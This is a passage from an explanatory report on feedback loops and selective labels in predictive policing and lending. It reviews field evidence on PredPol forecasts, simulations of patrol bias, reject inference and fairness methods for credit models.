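The Baltimore results are useful for comparing methods, but they probably exaggerate the feedback. The simulation assumes that a single officer detects half the crimes in a neighbourhood, whereas police at the scene account for only about 6% of reported crimes. It also applies the same 40% reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which excludes the differences in reporting found in Bogotá. If white residents of Baltimore report fewer crimes than Black residents, the drift towards white neighbourhoods could be weaker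 in reality, or absent.

### Where the "true" crime comes from

Researchers can show that a forecast is biased only by comparing it with the real distribution of crime. Nobody knows that distribution, so each of these studies had to use its own substitute.

| Study | What counts as true crime | How patrols affect the records |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Drug use estimated from a health survey | No effect in the first test, 20% more crimes in the second |
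| Akpinar and colleagues | Artificial crimes matched to a victim survey | No effect |
| Chapman and colleagues | Mainly crimes scattered at random | Recording rises with the forecast |
| Semsar and colleagues | Crimes in the city's database | Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime |

This choice can determine the result. The Baltimore researchers treated the city's database as a complete list of crimes, although they acknowledge that it isn't. If they had studied drug crime in Oakland the same way, they would have treated the concentration of arrests in West Oakland as a concentration of crime, and patrols that matched it would have looked fair. Their finding that patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods in Baltimore therefore does not contradict the Oakland study, which used a different standard.

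The Oakland standard places drug crime where users live, but people also buy, sell and use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied in HRDAG's FAQs that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. That is a reasonable defence for possession, but much less so for dealing. If dealers were concentrated in the two areas that police targeted, the algorithm's targeting was less disproportionate than it seemed.

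Some researchers try to avoid the problem by looking for unusual records instead of missing crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An area that stands out may deserve an audit, but according to the paper, the difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

Simulations can still test general claims well. The Bogotá study needed only one plausible simulated city to refute the idea that victim reports guarantee fair forecasts, and the random-crime study showed that patrols can create hotspots where no real ones exist. Neither study can show how large the bias is in a particular city. Its size depends heavily on how many more crimes officers record because a forecast sent them to an area, and these researchers all had to assume that number. Measuring it requires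 sending real officers to some forecast areas and not to others.

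## What happened where police used forecasts

The best-known trial with real officers, which took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, compared forecasts made by an algorithm with forecasts made by people. It did not send officers to some forecast areas and keep them away from others.

### The Los Angeles trial

The trial ran in three police divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest), where officers worked from the daily maps of 20 boxes described earlier. PredPol's algorithm and a police crime analyst each made a map, and a random draw decided which one the officers received. Nobody told them which one they had. The officers logged their visits on in-car computers.

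Mohler and colleagues ran the trial to test whether the algorithm reduced crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant. The difference between the two falls was not, so the trial is weak evidence that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the think tank R Street, reports that a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

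*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) re-examines the Los Angeles data for racial bias. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and R Street notes that several of the original trial paper's authors held a financial stake in the company. The table adds up the 2018 paper's counts for Black, Latino and white people across the three divisions, and scales North Hollywood's algorithm-day counts to match its larger number of analyst days.

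| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of all arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Latino share of all arrests | 45% | 46% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of arrests inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
| Latino share of arrests inside the boxes | 40% | 34% |

Across the divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same whichever map the officers had. But this comparison would probably have missed a bias in the boxes, because only 3% to 6% of arrests happened there.

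Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven points higher on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues allowed for differences between the divisions and found that a gap like this could easily arise by chance. But there were few arrests. In Southwest, where most of the box arrests happened, the Black share was 70% with the analyst's map and 76% with the algorithm's, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The researchers correctly report no significant difference, but their conclusion that under these conditions "predictive policing did not result in biased arrests" is stronger than the data allow.

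Arrests inside the boxes almost doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues explain that the algorithm chose boxes with about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same with both maps in two divisions and lower with the algorithm's map in Foothill. Their explanation is plausible, since the algorithm was meant to find places with more crime. However, an officer who discovers an offence and makes an arrest adds to both arrests and recorded crimes, so the ratio could stay level even if some of the extra crimes were recorded only because officers were there.

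The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop. It alternated between the algorithm's maps and the analyst's from day to day within the same division, and crimes recorded on any day went into the same police files. If Monday's patrols produced extra records, those records could affect both of Tuesday's maps. A loop would have distorted both sets of maps, so comparing them would have shown little or nothing. The comparison would also have shown little or nothing of any bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared, such as sending officers to Latino neighbourhoods too often.

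Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, or whether stops and searches that did not lead to arrest became more common. They also warn that forecasts of arrests, or of crimes that depend on police discretion, could turn out worse. The trial forecast only burglary and car crime, which victims usually have to report, so the urn model would predict a weak feedback loop anyway.

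### Boxes that officers never saw

A change to one department's software made a more useful comparison possible. *Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2023), studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. Until November 2019, the software chose 24 boxes on the map per district for each day shift, using records of car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and reports of shots fired. The department then added home and commercial burglaries, which changed the boxes chosen. The software kept calculating the boxes from the original crime types but stopped sending them to officers.

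Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw with boxes that the same formula had picked but officers no longer saw. The estimates, given per 1,000 boxes per shift, also account for each box's recent crime and for the new list.

| Type of record | Average in forecast boxes | Estimated effect of showing the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
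| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring boxes. Calls about shots fired went up, perhaps because officers were near enough to hear the shots or because residents were more willing to call. The evidence that traffic incidents increased is weaker, but an increase would make sense because police mostly record these incidents when they stop a driver.

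This is the closest field research has come to observing a feedback loop. The software learned from calls about shots fired, and a forecast led to more of those records, which would raise later forecasts for the same box. But the software also learned from records of most of the serious crimes, and those fell by about five times as much as the shots-fired records rose. If both estimates are right and the formula treats the records alike, later forecasts for the patrolled boxes would fall overall, whereas a runaway loop would raise them.

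Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. This jurisdiction did not give it data on traffic incidents. However, The Markup (2021) reported that Piscataway, New Jersey, received forecasts labelled as traffic offences, so the balance could have been different there.

Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes that officers saw, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. The difference was marginally significant in those boxes alone and clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes. Black people also seemed to face more arrests in traffic incidents. Using a forecast can therefore make an area safer while widening the racial gap in arrests there.

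These results have two main weaknesses. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the rise in calls about shots fired is the main evidence that they followed the map. The comparison also relies heavily on a single date, and something else may have changed around then. A second method, which compared boxes just above and just below the cut-off for the map, also found a fall in serious crime.

### Millions of leaked forecasts

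Most of PredPol's customers did not run a trial. Most of what is known about them comes from an investigation of 38 American agencies by The Markup and Gizmodo, whose reporters found the company's forecasts on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million forecasts from 2018 to 2021 and compared the number of forecasts for each small census area with data on who lived there.

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a larger share of low-income households. In 28, the areas with the fewest forecasts were whiter than average. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 forecasts over 29 months for the neighbourhood around one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

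The pattern was common but often weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between an area's number of forecasts and the Black share of its population was 0.16, and for the white share −0.26. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In some of these, many of the forecasts were for shopping-centre car parks and main roads in whiter, richer areas.

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate forecasts, and that the files for at least 20 others included forecasts made after their contracts ended. The Markup had already removed the forecasts that fell outside the dates of use. MacDonald said of the racial pattern that the software had no demographic information and that some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

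That reply deserves to be taken seriously, because the reporters compared the forecasts with data on residents, not on actual crime. A forecast can be accurate and still target mostly poor neighbourhoods. It can also be wrong in a way that police records would not reveal, because of the differences in reporting rates described above. The leaked data show who lived in the targeted areas, but whether those areas received too many forecasts has to be inferred.

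PredPol's founders had already found a similar pattern. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. They also designed a version that spread patrols more evenly but matched later crime reports less well. They thought it might still be more accurate than human forecasts. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted this version because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

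Whether the forecasts affected residents depends on how officers used them, and hardly anyone could say how they did. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute at most forecast locations. Eleven agencies gave the reporters arrest records, which showed that arrest rates in forecast areas were about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. The most heavily targeted areas had high arrest rates overall. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could software that sent officers back to streets they already patrolled.

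### Plainfield ignored its forecasts

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only one of the 38 agencies to release more than a few days of records on whether officers had visited the boxes. Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 forecasts for the city, and officers were in the forecast box at the forecast time for 129 of them. Plainfield officials said those visits were coincidences, because the department never used the forecasts to direct patrols. But in a testimonial on the company's website, a sergeant who retired in 2018 said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

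Plainfield was a good place to test the software's accuracy because the lack of patrols meant officers could not have deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts for places officers did not visit matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

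A low rate is partly unavoidable, since a burglary on any one block during any one shift is rare even in a high-crime area. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts a match when a crime fell within a box 600 feet square during a shift of about 11 hours. Plainfield covers roughly six square miles, so the forecasts of robbery and serious assault covered about 2% of the city's area and hours. If those crimes had happened at random places and times, about 3 of the 139 reported would have matched a forecast, but 20 did. For burglary, about 4 of 116 would have matched by chance, and 8 did.

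The Markup describes the software as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault, although a list of the city's usual trouble spots might have worked as well. The software was still of little practical use, because an officer who visited every box would almost always have found nothing. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that sending police where no crime occurs can also do harm.

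### How much evidence there is of a runaway loop

None of these studies observed a runaway feedback loop. The table sets out what they found on each step that a loop needs.

| Where | Did officers follow the forecasts? | What happened to crime or arrests? | Who bore the burden? | Was there a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles trial | Yes, when free | Arrests in the boxes were about twice as high as with analysts' maps | No significant ethnic difference between the two maps | The design could not show a slow one |
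| 38 PredPol agencies | Mostly unknown | No clear link between forecasts and arrests in 11 agencies | Forecasts fell more on Black, Latino and poor areas | Not measured |
| Plainfield | Officials say no | No arrest traced to a forecast | Not applicable without patrols | Not possible without patrols |
| Jabri's jurisdiction | Probably | Serious crime fell, calls about shots fired rose | The racial gap in some arrests widened | One step observed, not the full cycle |

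The direct field evidence therefore covers only one step of the cycle, in one jurisdiction, where a larger effect worked in the opposite direction. Claims that predictive policing has produced runaway loops in real cities are inferred from mathematics and simulations. The urn model implies that this inference is much stronger for drug offences than for burglary and car theft.

Few people have been in a position to look for feedback loops, so the lack of observed loops is not good evidence that they are absent. A proper test would need several years of forecasts, logs of where officers went, and crime records that distinguish police discoveries from victims' reports. Plainfield's crime reports did not make that distinction. To tell a loop from a real rise in crime, the test would also need some areas where officers never received the forecasts and a separate measure of crime, such as a survey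 of victims.

### Stops that produce their own evidence

A single arrest can also make a forecast look correct. In February 2019, a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a non-smoking area by a train station. PredPol had forecast a crime for that place and time. The officer checked Moses's name, found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine and jailed him overnight. Nobody has shown that the forecast brought the officer to the station, but on paper an arrest took place where PredPol had forecast a crime.

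The same thing can happen on a larger scale when police use scores to choose whom to stop. Suppose that 3% of drivers on a road carry something illegal, and that the score is useless because flagged drivers are no more likely to carry it than anyone else. Police search 1,000 flagged drivers and nobody else, and they find something in 30 cars. Their file then shows that every offender they caught had been flagged. They would have found another 30 by searching 1,000 unflagged drivers, but those offenders are not in the file. The score therefore looks effective even though every entry is true.

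This could happen in a programme run by the US Border Patrol. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency records number plates with a network of cameras, and that an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who pull the driver over for a minor reason, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view, and question and search them. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that policy and law limit their use.

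If the officer writes down only the minor traffic offence, the record becomes more misleading, because the search looks like the chance result of a routine stop and anything the officer finds looks like independent confirmation that the driver was suspicious. Defence lawyers may never learn about the score. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that prosecutors likewise do not disclose that PredPol's software recommended a patrol.

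The Associated Press documented the flags and the stops. A feedback loop would arise only if the agency also used the results of those stops to judge or retrain the algorithm. If it does, it should also search some drivers at random and compare how often it finds something on them with how often it finds something on flagged drivers. Random searches would burden innocent people too, and the law may not allow them, so the agency may have no acceptable way to find out whether the score works.

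### Forecasting in Britain and Canada

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Police elsewhere still use forecasts.

In Britain, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) used freedom of information requests to find that at least 33 police forces had used predictive tools, 32 to forecast where crime would occur and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools send police back to poor and minority areas that they already patrol heavily, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that the public would expect them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime.

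Both sides could be right about the facts, because an area can have a lot of reported crime and a long history of heavy policing. Amnesty's count shows how widely forces have used the tools, but not whether forecasts changed where officers went. In August 2025 the British government announced an initial £4 million for an interactive map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would use AI to predict where crime is likely to happen.

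Canada has the same gap in evidence. Butt (2026), writing for Law360 Canada in July, notes that police services there still use predictive tools, although the government has carried out no formal, transparent audits of their effects on racial discrimination.

### A forecast that exposed unequal policing in Chicago

Researchers can also use a forecasting model to examine the police. In 2022, Rotaru and co-authors at the University of Chicago published a model that predicts violent and property crime in small areas of Chicago about a week ahead. Ziosi and Pruss say in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) that no police department had deployed the model when they wrote. Its results are therefore evidence about ordinary policing, not about the effects of forecasts.

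The team modelled arrests as well as crimes, then simulated a rise in crime. Predicted arrests went up in wealthier neighbourhoods and down in poorer ones. In the actual records, crime rose by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor neighbourhoods between late winter and summer, but arrests per crime increased in the wealthier ones and decreased elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to police giving priority to wealthier areas when they are stretched.

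The difference in arrests is documented, but the explanation is an inference, because the team had no data on where officers were. Another possible explanation is that poorer areas have more summer crimes that are hard to solve. The finding suggests that poor neighbourhoods get too little police help when crime rises, whereas critics of PredPol mainly object that they get too many patrols. A senior academic whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed thought that the same communities were both over-policed and under-policed. That is possible if officers often stop people there for minor offences but solve few of the burglaries.

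Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about the model and about bias in policing. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector. The interviewees disagreed sharply about the bias. Some academics and police officers saw it as a problem of allocation and wanted patrols distributed better. One officer denied any over-policing, saying, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He wanted to use the model to send more police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A community worker thought that police should not use such a tool because it could never be neutral. Others wanted to collect data on police misconduct instead, or to spend money on addressing the causes of crime.

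The sample is small, and only eight of the 18 knew the algorithm directly, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. They also show how little control researchers have over a model once they publish it. Rotaru and co-authors warned that people might misread their results as a reason for heavier policing in poor areas, and one of the developers told Ziosi and Pruss that the tool should not directly decide where patrols go. But the code is open source, and police officers told the interviewer they wanted to acquire it.

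## Lending: repayment is known only for those who got a loan

A lender can learn whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Police can learn about crime on streets they never patrol from victims' reports, but a lender gets no such report about applicants it turns down. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only for people who received a certain decision. Bail decisions also produce selective labels, because a judge learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only by releasing them.

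A lender that retrains its model on its own loan records has no evidence of whether the people it rejected would have repaid, even if every entry is correct. If the model underestimates their chance of repaying, the next version has no data to correct the error.

### Why only one kind of mistake corrects itself

Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $30 and a default costs it $70. The lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, so it lends to any group with an estimated repayment rate of at least 70%. In Group A the true rate is 80%, but by bad luck only six of the first ten borrowers repaid. The lender estimates 60% and stops lending to the group. It then gets no new repayment data from Group A, so a year later its estimate is still 60%.

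In Group B the true repayment rate is 60%, but eight of the first ten borrowers repaid. The lender estimates 80% and makes another 200 loans, of which borrowers repay 120. With 128 of 210 loans now repaid, the lender lowers its estimate to 61% and stops lending to the group. The overestimate cost it $2,000, but the additional loans also gave it the data to correct the estimate.

The errors that last are therefore underestimates, and they are more likely for small groups. A group with a true repayment rate of 80% has about a 12% chance of repaying six or fewer of its first ten loans, but less than a 1% chance of repaying fewer than 70 of its first hundred. A group with little borrowing history can therefore be denied loans by chance, even without prejudice or false records.

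Real models usually pool information across similar applicants, so they have some chance to recover. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved that recovery is impossible if the first cut-off is too strict and no retrained model approves anyone the previous one would have rejected. Learning algorithms that change only in response to errors can behave this way once they make no errors on the accepted applicants. Repayment is rarely that predictable, so the proof describes an extreme case.

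In their less extreme lending simulation, a new bank also needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. It knows applicants' FICO scores (a common American credit score) but not how likely applicants with each score are to repay. The bank lends to applicants above some starting score, observes who repays, and fits a standard statistical model to the results. When the starting score was 650 or more, the bank's decisions ended up essentially useless, however much data it collected. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly ideal decisions. When its decisions were useless, the bank approved Black and white applicants at equal rates, so an auditor who checked only approval rates would have missed the failure.

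### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders' usual remedy is reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to the training data. The crudest version counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another, called parcelling, sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assigns defaults at an assumed rate within each band. A related method, reweighting, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, using only observed outcomes.

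Reject inference is cheap because the lender makes no additional loans. But if the lender in the example used its own model to fill in outcomes for Group A, it would mark 40% of the applicants as defaulters, and retraining would return the same 60% repayment estimate. This harms creditworthy applicants, because defaults that never happened are counted as evidence against them and others like them.

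To test such methods, a researcher needs to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 ordinary loans, 18,047 rejections and 1,967 applicants approved at random, including people the company would normally have turned down. Of the randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of ordinary borrowers.

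The table shows how well models trained in different ways performed on the randomly approved group. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column averages over approval rates between 20% and 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
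| Count all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

One reject inference method skips the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, and guesses whether others would have repaid only when a simple model is confident about them. Even so, it reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points. Its developers concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a model.

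These methods were more successful for evaluating models. When a model was tested only on accepted applicants, the estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12. Adding probable outcomes for rejected applicants cut that error to about 0.01. The study measured accuracy and profit but did not compare social groups, so it cannot show whether any of these methods helps a group the lender has underrated.

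### Lending in order to learn

If a lender approves some applicants at random, it can see whether they repay instead of guessing. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can learn the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan. The lender can approve all applicants above the cut-off and a small random share of those below it, then weight each outcome by one divided by that person's chance of approval. Police could correct for uneven patrols in the same way.

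Suppose the lender approves 50 random applicants from Group A and about 40 repay. The group's recorded repayment rate becomes 46 out of 60, or 77%, so the group can borrow again, and the lender earns $500 from the experiment. If the true repayment rate had been 60%, about 30 would have repaid and the lender would have lost $500. On average, the experiment loses money only if the rejections were justified, but the lender cannot know in advance whether they were.

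Monedo's random approvals produced about 530 more seriously late loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. At $375 a loan, the average that Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit estimates, those loans would cost about $200,000 if the company recovered nothing. Random approvals can also harm borrowers. About 1,300 of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, and a default can damage a person's finances and later access to credit. Restricting the experiment to borderline applicants would reduce the harm, but the lender would learn little about people far below the approval cutoff.

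Laura Blattner, a Stanford economist, has suggested that banks should lend to some people with fairly low scores "and see who pays". She told Stanford's business school that some financial technology companies already do this.

Blattner and Scott Nelson found a natural experiment in bank lending. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. If ten additional loans bring three additional defaults, the default rate among the extra borrowers is 30%. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) applies this method to people who refinanced a mortgage. Among the extra borrowers, 6.9% of those from ethnic minorities defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others.

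More than nine in ten of these borderline borrowers therefore did not default within two years, although approved borrowers on average defaulted even less often. The similar rates also suggest that banks did not hold minority applicants to a noticeably stricter standard. They do not show whether the banks had equally good information about both groups.

### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages, incomes and probable ethnicity. They dealt with selective labels by looking at other debts, since people who fail to get a mortgage often still have a credit card or car loan. Among approved applicants, serious trouble with those debts was closely related to mortgage default.

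VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was less accurate for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. In a separate statistical model of mortgage lending, the random error in minority applicants' scores had an estimated standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants.

A noisy score can hurt good applicants even if it is right on average. A lender that knows a score is unreliable should rely more on what it knows about the group as a whole:

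estimate = (h₀μ + hs) / (h₀ + h)

Here μ is the group's average creditworthiness and s is the applicant's score. The weight h is one over the variance of the score's error, and h₀ is one over the variance of creditworthiness within the group. Suppose two applicants both score 80, both come from groups with an average of 50, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 60. With h and h₀ both equal to 1, the first applicant's estimate is 65. If the typical error in the second applicant's score is 2.2 times as large, h falls to about 0.21 and the estimate is only 55, so the lender approves the first applicant and rejects the second.

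Noise also helps some applicants who are likely to default, because it pulls low scores up towards their group's average. But it reduces approvals overall when that average is below the approval cutoff, as is likely for the disadvantaged groups in the study. Lenders approved about 35% of applications from these groups, compared with over 50% from other applicants.

Blattner and Nelson then tried to repair the scores by training a separate model for each group and reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. Reweighting had narrowed a gap in Amsterdam because it changed whom the model flagged, but it cannot add information that a credit file lacks.

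Differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files explained about half of the accuracy gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default, which made later behaviour harder to predict. More volatile incomes may explain some of the remaining gap.

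Making minority applicants' scores as precise as other people's would, by the lending model's estimate, raise their approval rate by eight percentage points and close about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from fewer rejections of people who deserved a loan. The other half of the gap would remain because minority applicants also had a higher average risk of default, which more precise scores would not change.

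For low-income applicants, equal precision would raise approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also stop mistakenly approving some people. This estimate is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to poorer borrowers. Both estimates assume a simplified market in which lenders compete perfectly and decide only whether to lend, not what interest to charge.

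The study therefore supports the data-centred view up to a point, because much of the approval gap would disappear with better data. But cleaning the data can't lengthen a short repayment history. Blattner and Nelson warn of "credit score hysteresis", in which unequal access to credit leaves some people with thin files, which then keep their access unequal. Innovations in credit reporting could help, but people mostly build a credit history by borrowing, so fixing thin files also depends on whom lenders approve.

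### More flexible models

*Credit Scores*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a larger benefit from better modelling. It compares a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default. The model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it improved their standing. This is partly compatible with the earlier result, since a model can become more accurate for a disadvantaged group and still be less accurate for them than for everyone else. But this result points to better models as the priority, while the earlier one points to more complete credit files.

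A more accurate model can also make a group worse off. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. They give two reasons why a more flexible model might affect groups differently. It can combine its inputs into a proxy for race, and it can fit curved relationships that a simpler model treats as straight lines.

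The second effect can occur even if the model has no information about group membership. Suppose the true risk of default is 2% plus x² percentage points, where x is some financial characteristic. In one group, half the people have x = −1 and half have x = 1, so everyone's risk is 3%. In another group of the same size, the values are −2 and 2, so everyone's risk is 6%. Both groups have an average x of zero. A straight line fitted to the combined data is flat and predicts a 4.5% risk for everyone. A curved model predicts the correct 3% and 6%, so the first group gets cheaper loans and the second pays more. Fuster and colleagues illustrate the same point with a group that is made worse off because its characteristics vary more.

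In the mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. When they simulated a credit market, the new models increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. But the models also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, as they explain in a column for VoxEU. An audit that covered only approvals would therefore show an improvement and miss the growing disparity in interest rates.

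Some of that disparity may reflect real differences in risk that the older models captured less accurately. Improving a model's accuracy does not settle whether a lender should charge for those differences, because that is a question about how the lender uses the prediction.

### Fairness when rejected applicants are invisible

Auditing a lender is also difficult because the usual fairness measures need outcomes for everyone. One common measure, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. If a lender calculates this chance using only the people it approved, the approval rate is 100% for both groups, so the gap is always zero.

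Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, designed a method to avoid this trap. A second model predicts the missing outcomes, and the lender measures fairness on the real and predicted outcomes together. Errors in those predictions can hide unfairness, as is easiest to see with a simpler measure, the gap in the share of each group able to repay:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

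For each group, r is the share of applicants rejected and e is the average error in the predictions about them. Suppose the true gap in repayment rates is 15 percentage points in favour of group 1. The lender rejects 60% of group 0 and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected applicants by 10 points, but makes no error on average about the rejected applicants in group 1. This raises group 0's measured repayment rate by 6 points (60% of 10), so the measured gap is only 9 points.

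The method limits both the measured gap and a cautious estimate of the error. It learns by trial and error, with a penalty when the applicants it rejects differ too much from those it accepted before. The penalty leads it to approve more applicants where its predictions are uncertain, which provides the missing repayment data.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated loan market based on real credit scores. Scores ran from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

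| Simulated lender | Gap in approval among people who would repay | Average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods that ignored fairness or checked it only on accepted applicants | 0.30–0.41 | 1,625–1,630 |
| A fairness method that could see every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| The new method | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| The new method, with outright rejection of the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

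The new method nearly eliminated the gap, but the lender's gain on its starting money was about 60% smaller. Missing outcomes do not seem to explain most of that cost, because the method that was given every outcome earned even less. Equal treatment of people who would repay was itself expensive in this market. Rejecting the weakest applicants recovered some of the money and kept the gap small, which makes the approach more practical for a real lender.

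In other simulations, the method reduced the gap to 0.05 in a bail setting but only to 0.12 in school admissions, where no method reached the target of 0.05. All the simulations used simple invented rules for how people's circumstances change, so they show that the method can work but not what a bank would gain or lose.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for a way to avoid random approvals. It assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and limits how much those chances can differ for each unit of difference between applicants. If an accepted applicant has a 70% chance and the limit is 15 points per unit, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a chance between 55% and 85%. The lender then trains its model against the worst case within such ranges.

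In a simulated loan market, this method came closer than the competing methods to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. It performed about equally well when the researchers set the limit 50% too high or too low. But a lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone. When the researchers estimated the limit instead of assuming it, they used a small set of applicants whom the simulated lender had accepted at random.

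## Decisions that change the outcome they predict

Lending can change an applicant's chance of repaying, but the methods for filling in missing repayments treat that chance as fixed. A loan may pay for training that leads to a better job, or it may become a debt the borrower cannot manage. A high interest rate can cause a default that a lower rate would have prevented. Even complete and correct records can therefore describe outcomes that the lender's own decisions helped to create.

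### Changing the records or changing the people

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the process a decision alters. All five can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending example | Problem it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
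| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many rejections stop applying | Unrepresentative data |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan pays for training, or becomes a burden | Historical bias |
| Feature | The person's recorded traits | A credit score rises after repayment | Measurement bias |
| Outcome | Whether the predicted event happens | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |
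| Model | Which cases enter the next training file | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved | Unrepresentative data |

The patrol urn and the selective labels problem are both model loops. They distort the records without changing the crime or the borrowers, so someone with better information could in principle correct the records.

Individual and outcome loops are harder to correct because they change people's lives. If a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the default really happened and belongs in the file. Pagan and colleagues link outcome loops to measurement bias, since a default is only a stand-in for underlying creditworthiness. That makes sense for a borrower who would have repaid at a normal rate. But checking the data cannot identify such borrowers, because nobody recorded what they would have done at a different rate.

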